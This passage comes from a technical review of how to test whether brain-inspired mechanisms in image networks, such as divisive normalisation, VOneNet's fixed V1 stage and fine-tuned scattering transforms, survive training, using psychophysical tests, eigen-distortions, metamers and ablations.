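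Substituting preset values has the same problem with scale. Setting b = 0.5 in the trained network makes the layer's outputs 12 to 27 times larger, so accuracy drops whether or not normalisation would help. The experimenter should first multiply the outputs by a constant that restores their average size. The later layers are also worth retraining, because they have adapted to responses that are barely normalised.

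**Comparing weight updates.** Normalisation also affects learning, because a change in one unit's drive affects its neighbours' responses through the denominator. For a unit with a drive of 1 and a pool of 2, the effect of a neighbour's drive on the response is 67 per cent as large as the effect of the unit's own drive in the preset layer, and 2 per cent as large in the trained layer:

|effect of neighbour| / effect of own drive = x / (b + pool − x)

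To see whether this matters for learning, the experimenter computes the weight updates for the same pictures twice, once with the full derivative and once treating the denominator as a constant. In the flat layer, the two sets should point in almost the same direction. The comparison is worthwhile because inhibitory units can produce nearly the same activity as layer normalisation but lead to quite different weight updates.

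Cosine similarity ignores the size of an update, so this test can miss that the flat layer shrinks every error passing back through it about 42-fold. The result also applies to only one moment in training. A layer that is flat at the end may have normalised strongly at first and influenced what the other layers learned, so the experimenter should repeat the test on copies of the network saved during training.

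Changing the network's internal activity is the most direct test of the prediction. The unit has a drive of 1, and its neighbours have a total drive of 1. The experimenter then doubles the neighbours' activity. The unit's response falls by 29 per cent in the preset layer, which passes because the fall exceeds the 25 per cent threshold, and by 2 per cent in the trained layer, which fails.

The neighbours also send their activity to the next layer, so doubling it can affect the network's final output independently of normalisation. To avoid this, the experimenter can change only the copy of the activity that enters the denominator. The change should also stay within the range that real pictures produce, because raising the pool to an unrealistic value such as 1,000 would make the trained layer appear to normalise strongly.

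| Test | Preset, b = 0.5 | Trained, b = 40 | Exposes the flat layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 90% | 90% | No |
| Pool weights alone | 1 | 1 | No |
| Denominator on real inputs | 1.5 to 3.5 | 41 to 43 | Yes |
| Growth in response when drive rises fourfold | 1.6-fold | 3.9-fold | Yes |
| Fall in response with a mask | 57% | 5% | Yes |
| Fall in response on repetition | 0% | 0% | No |
| Accuracy with division deleted | 15% | 12% | No |
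| Accuracy with average denominator | 71% | 90% | Yes |
| Neighbour's effect relative to own drive | 67% | 2% | Yes |
| Fall when neighbours double | 29% | 2% | Yes |

### Psychophysical batteries

Psychophysics measures perception with simple, controlled patterns. Researchers can run a set of these tests on any model that predicts how different two pictures look, even if nobody can interpret its internal parts.

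*A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of ten facts about human vision between the retina and V1. Two concern how sensitive the colour-opponent channels are to different wavelengths and how brightness and colour responses level off. The other eight concern patterns, and cover the shape of receptive fields, contrast sensitivity for grey and for coloured patterns, how responses level off with contrast and differ between frequencies, and the effects of a mask's energy, frequency and orientation.

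They applied the checklist to three models, in work first presented in 2022. BioMultiLayer is a cascade of filters and normalisation stages with biologically motivated forms. PerceptNet, the unconstrained predecessor of Parametric PerceptNet, learned from human ratings. Bio U-Net contains divisive normalisation and learned to segment scenes. BioMultiLayer came closest to human vision, followed by PerceptNet and then Bio U-Net.

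Vila-Tomás and colleagues attribute Bio U-Net's poor result to its architecture, which they say includes only divisive normalisation and none of the other visual stages. But in their abstract they describe Bio U-Net as having the same encoder as PerceptNet. If the abstract is right, the difference in training task is a better explanation. They also acknowledge that BioMultiLayer has the right receptive fields because its designers imposed them. Its success with masks may also be partly built in, since one of the two papers cited for the model, *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, describes adjusting it by hand to fix its masking.

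A fine pattern is harder to see on a fine background than on a coarse one. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* placed fine and coarse patterns on backgrounds with four contrasts and three orientations, and recorded the responses of the units tuned to each pattern. In the model fitted to human ratings, coarse backgrounds suppressed the response to a fine pattern as much as fine backgrounds did. Reducing the constants and the influence of coarse patterns in the pool fixed this. The correlation with the ratings did not change significantly, so comparing the model with ratings could not have shown which version had the right masking.

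Larger sets of tests give numerical scores. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 measures of picture and video quality. The detection tests compared a plain grey field with a faint Gabor pattern at many frequencies and contrasts. The masking tests added the pattern to a grating or to noise. The alignment score is the correlation between a measure's output and the pattern's contrast, where contrast is expressed as a multiple of the human threshold. The score is highest when a measure gives equal outputs for equally visible patterns.

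| Measure | Detection | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR-Y | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| LPIPS, using AlexNet | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.890 | 0.701 | 0.570 |
| ColorVideoVDP-ML, saliency version | 0.671 | 0.728 | 0.729 |
| ColorVideoVDP-ML, transformer version | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0.096 |

PSNR-Y is a useful baseline because it only compares pixel brightness and treats all spatial frequencies alike. It still scores 0.428 on detection, presumably because its output grows with contrast. A score of about 0.4 is therefore not evidence of human-like contrast sensitivity. LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a trained network, scores slightly below this baseline on detection but is excellent on masking, even though its training included no masking data.

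The last three rows are the most relevant to borrowed mechanisms. ColorVideoVDP is an explicit model of human vision that contains the same contrast sensitivity function that Hammou and colleagues used as their human reference, so its high detection score is expected. The two ML versions add a trained neural component. Both match human pattern detection less closely than the original, and the transformer version is worse than PSNR-Y. A model can still contain the original function when that function no longer controls its output, much as the final gains of Parametric PerceptNet spoiled a plausible contrast sensitivity. The saliency version does, however, improve on the original at masking by noise.

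A model can pass a single test for a trivial reason. To people, strong contrasts look about equally strong at all spatial frequencies, but how strong faint ones look depends on frequency. None of the 34 measures reproduced this difference. Measures that ignore frequency get strong contrasts right, but only because they treat all frequencies alike at every contrast, so they get faint ones wrong. Models therefore need to be tested at both high and low contrast.

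Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave nine tests to 45 image encoders in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* The encoders matched people better on masking than on detection, and how closely they matched appeared unrelated to how well they did on higher-level tasks. Cai and colleagues suggest that natural pictures contain plenty of masking but few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds.

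The researchers tried several ways of measuring the distance between two responses and kept the one most consistent with human data. This probably slightly overstates how well the models match humans. Anyone testing a specific mechanism should choose the layer and the distance measure before seeing any results.

A test battery usually evaluates a whole network, so it can't show which layer caused a success or failure. Repeating the masking test with the layer's denominator held at its average would show how much of the effect comes from that layer.

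### Pictures generated from the model

Test batteries contain only the patterns someone thought to include, so researchers can also use a model to generate the pictures that produce its most extreme predictions, and then ask people to look at them.

Maximum differentiation, which Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced in 2008, compares two models that predict how distorted a picture looks to people. A program starts with a distorted picture and changes it to make model A's predicted distortion as large as possible while keeping model B's the same. It then makes A's prediction as small as possible, again without changing B's. If people see the two results as very different, B doesn't account for something they notice. The program then swaps the models' roles and repeats the test.

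For example, suppose A has a normalising layer and B a flat one. B might predict that noise of the same strength is equally visible in clear sky and in dense foliage, while A predicts that the foliage hides it. People would find the noise harder to see in the foliage, as A predicts. However, the method only ranks one model against another, and *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* warns that convincing pictures of this kind may not guarantee that a model reproduces related effects, such as cross-masking.

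Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, developed a method that compares each model directly with people. Let f(x) be the model's responses to a picture x. If every response has the same amount of random noise, the matrix

J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

describes how sensitive the model is to any small change in the picture. The eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue λ is the change that the model predicts people will notice most easily, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the change they should find hardest to notice. These are the eigen-distortions. The predicted detection threshold is proportional to 1/√λ, so if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, people should detect the first distortion at a third of the strength they need for the second.

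For a real picture, J is too large to store, but a program can multiply it by a given distortion without storing it. The program starts with random noise, then repeatedly multiplies it by J and rescales the result until it converges to the most noticeable distortion. A similar procedure finds the least noticeable one.

Berardino and colleagues trained several models to predict the ratings in TID2008, the database used for Parametric PerceptNet. One was a general-purpose convolutional network with 436,908 parameters. Another, VGG-IQA, had 13 trained weights and used the layers of an object classifier. The On-Off model, with 12 parameters, imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus. It used centre-surround filters, then divided their output by local brightness and local contrast. Three reduced versions left out some of these steps.

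In a test using eigen-distortions of six photographs, nineteen people saw each original and its distorted copy one after the other and chose the one that looked more distorted, in 120 trials per distortion. The threshold was the distortion strength at which they were right 75 per cent of the time. For a good model, the threshold for the distortion it predicts to be least noticeable should be many times the threshold for the one it predicts to be most noticeable.

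| Model | Local division | Correlation with unseen ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | No | 0.86 |
| VGG-IQA | No | 0.84 |
| On-Off | Yes | 0.82 |
| LGG (reduced) | Yes | 0.83 |
| LG (reduced) | Yes | 0.74 |
| LN (reduced) | No | 0.66 |

All three models with local division were significantly better than the convolutional network and VGG-IQA at predicting which distortions people notice. This was true of the LG model even though its correlation with the ratings was 0.12 lower than the convolutional network's. Choosing a model by its correlation with the ratings would therefore have meant choosing one that was worse at predicting what people notice.

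The models with local division are also tiny, so their size might explain the result. But the LN model is small too, and its eigen-distortions were less accurate than LG's, which suggests that the division itself matters.

Eigen-distortions should be able to reveal a flat normalisation layer. If the pool changes little, a unit's sensitivity to its own drive is roughly 1/(b + pool). In the preset layer of the invented example, this sensitivity varies more than twofold between quiet and busy parts of a picture, so the least noticeable distortion should fall mostly in the busy parts. In the trained layer it varies by only 5 per cent, which should have almost no effect on where the distortion falls. However, the method compares only the most and least noticeable distortions. As *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) explains, it can't separate two models whose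 extreme distortions are similar but whose sensitivities differ in between.

The third approach is to look for changes to an input that a model ignores completely. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. To generate one, a program records a layer's responses to a picture, then adjusts the pixels of a random-noise image until that image produces the same responses. If the result looks nothing like the original to a person, the model has discarded information that people use. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to show that biological and artificial networks ignore different changes.

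The fully trained Parametric PerceptNet is colour-blind, so two pictures that differ only in the lost colour direction are metamers for the network, though most people can tell them apart. For the invented layer, near-metamers are more informative. Raising a lone unit's drive from 2 to 3 changes its response by 7 per cent in the preset layer and by 47 per cent in the trained one. The preset layer, which normalises, therefore responds almost identically to a picture and a higher-contrast copy, while the flat trained layer doesn't.

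### Why removal can mislead

If removing a mechanism has little effect, another layer may be doing the same job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has two normalisation layers in a row, each computing y = x / (0.5 + x). Its classifier works as long as responses to the same object vary by no more than threefold, and the input contrast varies tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.

| Layers in place | Range of responses | Classifier works? |
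|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.7-fold | Yes |
| Either one | 2.8-fold | Yes |
| Neither | 10-fold | No |

Removing both normalisation layers shows that the network needs normalisation. If only one is removed, the other compensates without any retraining, because it receives a wider range of inputs and compresses them more. Removing one layer at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

Retraining a network after removing a mechanism lets other layers learn the missing function. The result shows whether a network can work without the mechanism, but reveals little about what the mechanism did in the original network. For example, removing inhibitory units before training made no significant difference when layer normalisation was present, but similar units learned to normalise when it was absent.

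Removing part of a network also does general damage, so the test needs a control. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, studied networks that remove noise from pictures. They used 35 colour illusions, in which two identical patches look different because of their surroundings, and found channels that responded differently to the two patches. Setting 140 of these channels to zero reduced the difference in a later layer's responses by 43.8 per cent. Setting 140 random channels to zero reduced it by an average of 4.7 per cent across 500 random sets, so general damage can't explain the effect.

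However, they used the same pictures to choose the channels and measure the effect. When they chose the channels for each picture using only the other pictures, the median reduction was 21.8 per cent. The true effect is probably closer to this smaller figure.

Ranka and Chopra also inserted the activity produced by an illusion while the network processed a matched picture without the illusion, and the output pixels did not measurably change. Experimenters need to measure both internal activity and output, because a removal test based only on the final picture would have missed these channels, while a test of internal activity alone would have exaggerated their effect on the output.

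### New inputs and untrained networks

An explanation based on one set of pictures may fail on another. On ordinary photographs, the invented layer divides its input by about 42, so it can accurately be called flat. If glare raises the pool to 60, the denominator more than doubles to 100 and the layer does normalise. The description then fails on pictures where normalisation may be most useful. The experimenter should therefore use the explanation to predict the layer's responses to fog, glare or unusual contrasts before testing the network on them.

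Some effects come from the architecture, so good results on new pictures don't show that training produced the mechanism. Vila-Tomás and colleagues gave both the constrained and unconstrained versions of PerceptNet 500 sets of random parameters. Before training, the constrained version tended to agree better with human ratings, and its scores varied less. Part of its agreement with people after training therefore comes from the form of its layers.

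Untrained networks can reproduce a result that looks like learned perception. In one of Ranka and Chopra's tests, the internal signal after training followed the strength of an illusion almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.976. Untrained networks reached about 0.95, but the signal rose with the illusion in some and fell in others, depending on the random start. Only the consistent direction could therefore be credited to training, and testing a single untrained network would not have shown that the direction varied.

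If the invented layer started with b = 0.5, it would also pass the masking test before training. If b then stayed at 0.5, passing again after training would not show that normalisation helps with the task, because training might not have changed the layer. Replacing the denominator with its average in the trained network and checking whether accuracy falls would show whether the network depends on normalisation.

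## Fixing a mechanism in advance or limiting how far training moves it

To protect a mechanism during training, designers can either fix its parameters in advance or start them at values with a known meaning and penalise movement away from those values. Both methods usually reduce accuracy, as freezing layers did in Parametric PerceptNet, and both leave part of the network unexplained.

### VOneNet's fixed model of V1

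VOneNet is an image classifier whose first stage is a preset model of the primary visual cortex (V1). In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) designed this stage to imitate V1, not specifically to make the network robust, and then tested how well the network resists white-box attacks. An attacker who knows all of a network's parameters uses the derivatives of its loss to find tiny pixel changes that cause mistakes. Across 30 existing classifiers, those whose internal responses better predicted the activity of macaque V1 neurons also withstood such attacks better (correlation 0.85).

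The fixed stage has three steps:

- Gabor filters with 512 output channels process the picture. A program draws their orientations, sizes and frequencies at random from distributions measured in V1.
- Half of the channels imitate simple cells by replacing negative values with zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes wherever the light and dark bars fall, by combining two filters a quarter of a cycle apart.
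- Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its response, much as the spike counts of real neurons vary.

A trained layer then reduces the 512 channels to the number that the next stage expects, and a standard classifier with its first block removed processes the output. Dapello and colleagues trained these later layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared the full model with ResNet50, the classifier they had adapted, and with two of the best defences of the time.

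| Network | Clean pictures | White-box attacks | Noise, blur and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet50 trained on attacked pictures | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet50 trained on noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

VOneNet resisted adversarial attacks almost as well as the network trained on them, and lost far less accuracy on clean images. It scored only about one percentage point higher than ResNet50 on images with ordinary corruptions.

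Most of VOneNet's resistance to attacks depends on its noise. Without the noise, the Gabor filters and the two cell types raise accuracy under attack by only 4 points. Noise alone isn't sufficient, because adding it to an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement.

Dapello and colleagues also switched off the noise in the trained VOneNet during both attacks and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so they conclude that training with noise had taught the later layers more robust responses. Someone who credited the V1 filters with blocking the attacks, based on the diagram, would miss most of the explanation.

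A close match with biology doesn't explain the robustness either. VOneNet predicts V1 activity about equally well with and without noise, though its robustness differs greatly between the two cases. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions, instead of the distributions measured in V1, changed the average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### The trained layers after the front end

The benefit of a fixed front end depends on the network behind it. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, put a noise-free version of the V1 stage in front of two classifiers and tested them on corrupted images. Compared with the original networks, accuracy rose by 10.3 per cent for ResNet18 but only 2.8 per cent for VGG16.

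They then added a fixed model of the retina and lateral geniculate nucleus before the V1 stage, with centre-surround filters and normalisation for brightness and contrast. The gains grew to 18.1 and 20.7 per cent, and accuracy on clean pictures was 3 to 4 per cent lower than in the original networks. Of all the corruptions, the combined front end handled blur worst with ResNet18 and best with VGG16. The front end's fixed computation was the same in both networks, so nobody could have predicted this difference from a description of the front end alone.

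A trained layer compresses the 512 channels of VOneNet's front end. It can give a channel a weight of zero, in which case the rest of the network never uses it. If it adds up the channels for all orientations with equal weights, the sum no longer distinguishes vertical stripes from horizontal ones. So even if we know exactly what information the front end provides, we may not know which of it affects the answer.

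Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured how a brain-like property, the straightness of responses to video, changes after the fixed stage. A layer's responses to a video trace a path through the space of possible responses. Curvature is the average angle between successive steps of this path, so it is zero for a straight path and 90 degrees for one that turns at a right angle at every frame. Earlier experiments had found that human vision makes the paths of natural videos straighter than they are in the pixels.

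VOneNet's fixed filters also straightened the path. But curvature rose far above its level in the pixels at the noise step, and the trained layers never brought it back down. Switching off the noise reduced the increase but didn't remove it. Starting with a brain-like stage therefore didn't make the later stages brain-like in this respect. Classifiers with no model of V1 that were trained on adversarial images did straighten the videos by their final layers.

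### The algorithmic alignment gap

Penalizing how far training moves the parameters lets every layer adapt while discouraging large changes. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) use such a penalty in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* to address what they call the algorithmic alignment gap, in which an architecture matches an algorithm but its trained parameters no longer implement it.

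An interpretation of a neural network can be generic or specific. A generic interpretation applies to an architecture whatever its parameters are. For example, engineers can build a network whose layers correspond to the steps of an algorithm for sparse coding, which represents an input with as few active elements as possible. People may still call it a sparse-coding network after training has changed all its weights. A specific interpretation must describe what the network computes with its actual weights.

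Many brain-inspired networks have the same gap, but the algorithm in this study is the scattering transform, which comes from signal processing and isn't a model of the brain. Its filters are Morlet wavelets, which are Gabor filters adjusted so that their weights add up to zero. One of its outputs is

S = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ

where x is the picture, ∗ means applying a filter, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets and φ is a broad average. Each wavelet is a pair of filters a quarter of a cycle apart, and the vertical bars combine the pair's two responses into a single strength. If ψ₁ responds to fine vertical stripes, |x ∗ ψ₁| is a map of where those stripes are strong. The coarser wavelet ψ₂ then measures how their strength varies across the picture, and φ averages the result.

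Zhang and colleagues chose this algorithm to classify textures, such as bark or woven cloth. They treated a texture as a random pattern with the same statistics everywhere, so averages over one picture estimate the statistics of the whole class of patterns. To check that the scattering outputs capture texture, they adjusted random images until the images' outputs matched those of a real texture. The adjusted images came to look like that texture.

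### A texture classifier that starts as the algorithm

The network has four to six blocks of small filters. The filters start as exactly the wavelets of the scattering transform, each acting on one channel. The weights that can combine several channels start at zero. For two of the four datasets, the network also rescales and shifts each channel between blocks, which the original transform doesn't do.

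Zhang and colleagues first trained only a linear classifier on the network's outputs. They then trained everything, adding a penalty to the loss:

λ ‖θ − θ₀‖

Here θ is the list of filter weights and θ₀ is the list of their starting values. The penalty discourages movement but sets no maximum distance, so the weights can still move far if this lowers the classification loss enough. Zhang and colleagues tried λ = 0, 0.1 and 1, where 0 removes the penalty.

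They tested the network on textures (DTD and SuroTex), satellite pictures (EuroSAT) and photographs of materials (MINC-2500). They also tested ScatNet B.A., an existing network that keeps its wavelets fixed but learns how to combine channels. The table gives the accuracy after training on all the training pictures.

| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MINC-2500 | SuroTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random start | 34.1% | 92.0% | 55.4% | 98.8% |
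| Fixed scattering transform | 35.4% | 87.1% | 40.6% | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 43.3% | 94.5% | 57.2% | 98.9% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.1 | 42.3% | 93.2% | 53.3% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 40.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| ScatNet B.A. | 21.9% | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.5% |

Starting from the scattering transform helps, especially with little data. With eight or nine EuroSAT images per class, the network fine-tuned without a penalty reached 64.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 45.4 per cent for one trained from a random start and 27.8 per cent for the fixed transform.

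The penalty itself usually lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report results for 31 combinations of dataset and training-set size. The version without a penalty was the most accurate of the three fine-tuned versions in 25 combinations and less than one point behind in the other six.

### A bound on errors with new pictures

Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical reason to stay near the starting point. Let R be the largest distance that the parameters may move, and M the number of training pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within that distance satisfies

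new error ≤ training error + 4 √( [R² h ln(4dh) / τ² + ln(6M/δ)] / (M − 1) )

The new error is the error rate on unseen pictures. The training error here also counts correct answers that score above the runner-up by a margin of at most γ. The network has d weight matrices, and h is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them. A smaller R or more training pictures gives a tighter bound.

The formula holds only if the network is stable. For every network within R of the start, changing each weight matrix by up to τ must change every class score by less than γ/4 on every picture. A network that tolerates only a tiny τ has a much weaker bound.

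For the scattering network, the τ that Zhang and colleagues can guarantee shrinks as R grows, because errors can multiply from one filter to the next. With four filters in a row and a small γ, doubling R from 1 to 2 makes τ about 3.4 times smaller. R/τ, which largely determines the second term of the bound, then rises almost sevenfold, whereas it would only double if τ stayed fixed.

The bound is also very loose. Suppose R equals τ, the network has ten matrices with at most 100 rows or columns, M is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. The second term is then about 3.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the bound as a guide to design and measure performance on separate test pictures.

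The formula doesn't measure whether the interpretation survives, because it has no term for what the starting network computes. It would hold equally around a stable network with random weights, provided that nobody had used the training data to choose them. A small gap between training and test accuracy also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. On MINC-2500, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the gap from 20.2 to 3.0 points, but mainly because training accuracy fell from about 77 to 53 per cent. Test accuracy also fell, by 7 points.

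The stability condition comes closer to protecting the original computation. If training moved every matrix by less than τ, each class score would stay within γ/4 of its starting value. But fine-tuning could then correct only the mistakes the network had made by a small margin, so it would have little to improve.

### Distance and meaning

The argument for bounded fine-tuning assumes that a network near the original algorithm still computes roughly the same thing, but that depends on the direction in which the weights move. One example is a 5×5 filter whose weights sum to 0 and whose squared weights sum to 1.

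| Change to the filter | Distance moved | Effect on the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.02 to all 25 weights | 0.1 | Filter now responds to plain brightness |
| Reverse the sign of every weight | 2 | None, because the next step ignores the sign |
| Multiply every weight by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on its output by 10 | More than 9 | None |

Before the first change, an evenly lit area with brightness 1 produces no response. After it, the same area produces a response of 0.5, as large as the original filter's strongest response to stripes that vary by 0.1 around the average. The filter used to ignore brightness, but now its response doesn't reliably distinguish brightness from faint stripes. The third change is the same kind of harmless rescaling that can hide the strength of a normalisation layer.

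Zhang and colleagues tested the trained filters for this response to plain brightness. It was much smaller in the typical fine-tuned filter than in filters trained from a random start. The worst filters deteriorated as the training set grew, though the penalty limited the damage. The researchers also fitted a Morlet wavelet to each filter. With λ = 1, the fitted orientations, frequencies and widths had hardly changed, which is good evidence that most of the individual filters kept their form.

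They also compared filters that had moved the same distance, and found that filters initialized as wavelets stayed closer to the Morlet form than randomly initialized ones. They take this as evidence that the resemblance doesn't come only from moving less. But the random filters weren't wavelets to begin with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the starting point. A better control would be to move the original wavelets the same distance in random directions.

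The filters' shapes alone don't determine what the network computes, which also depends on the weights that combine channels. Zhang and colleagues report no separate test of those weights, and they didn't compare the fine-tuned network's outputs with the scattering outputs it started from. The weights could cancel a filter's response entirely. If the response is 1 and another channel adds −2 with a weight of 0.5, the total is zero, even though the original filter is still a perfect wavelet. In the EuroSAT network, each filter can combine 27 channels.

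The claim that the trained network "roughly retains the interpretation" is therefore plausible at λ = 1 but not established. On DTD, that network was 5.4 points more accurate than the fixed scattering transform, and the original algorithm can't explain this gain because it comes from what training changed. Setting the trained network's cross-channel weights back to zero would show how much of the gain depends on them. If most of the gain remained, the description "a scattering transform with slightly adjusted wavelets" would be much better supported.

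### Costs and guarantees

VOneNet's fixed stage lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 points, and about two-thirds of that loss came from the stage's random noise. However, because the stage is fixed, people can calculate what it does to any picture, apart from the noise, including pictures unlike those in training. This guarantee doesn't extend to the trained layers that follow.

With all the training data, a penalty of λ = 1 lowered scores by 1.2 to 7.2 points compared with fine-tuning without a penalty. Keeping the whole transform fixed lowered them by 4.3 to 16.6 points. The penalty applies to every filter in the network, so it limits change in far more of the computation than VOneNet's fixed stage does, but it doesn't guarantee that any filter has a particular role.

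Fixing the filters doesn't always lower accuracy if the rest of the network, which is trained, is large enough. ScatNet B.A. keeps its wavelets fixed and was 12 points more accurate on MINC-2500 than the best fine-tuned network. But it had 9.5 million parameters to the other network's 2.6 million, many of them in the trained layers that combine channels. The extra accuracy probably comes from those layers, and knowing the wavelets doesn't explain what the layers do. Adding trained parameters doesn't reliably help either. On DTD, ScatNet B.A. had nearly 27 million parameters and classified almost every training picture correctly, but only 22 per cent of the test pictures.

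Designers can also constrain each filter's form instead of how far it moves. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier design, the parametric scattering network, in which training can change a wavelet's scale, orientation, frequency and proportions, but the filter always remains a Morlet wavelet. It therefore can't develop the brightness response in the example above, however far the parameters move. The filter's role in the network can still change, as it did in Parametric PerceptNet, where the Gabor filters kept their form while training changed which colour signals they received.
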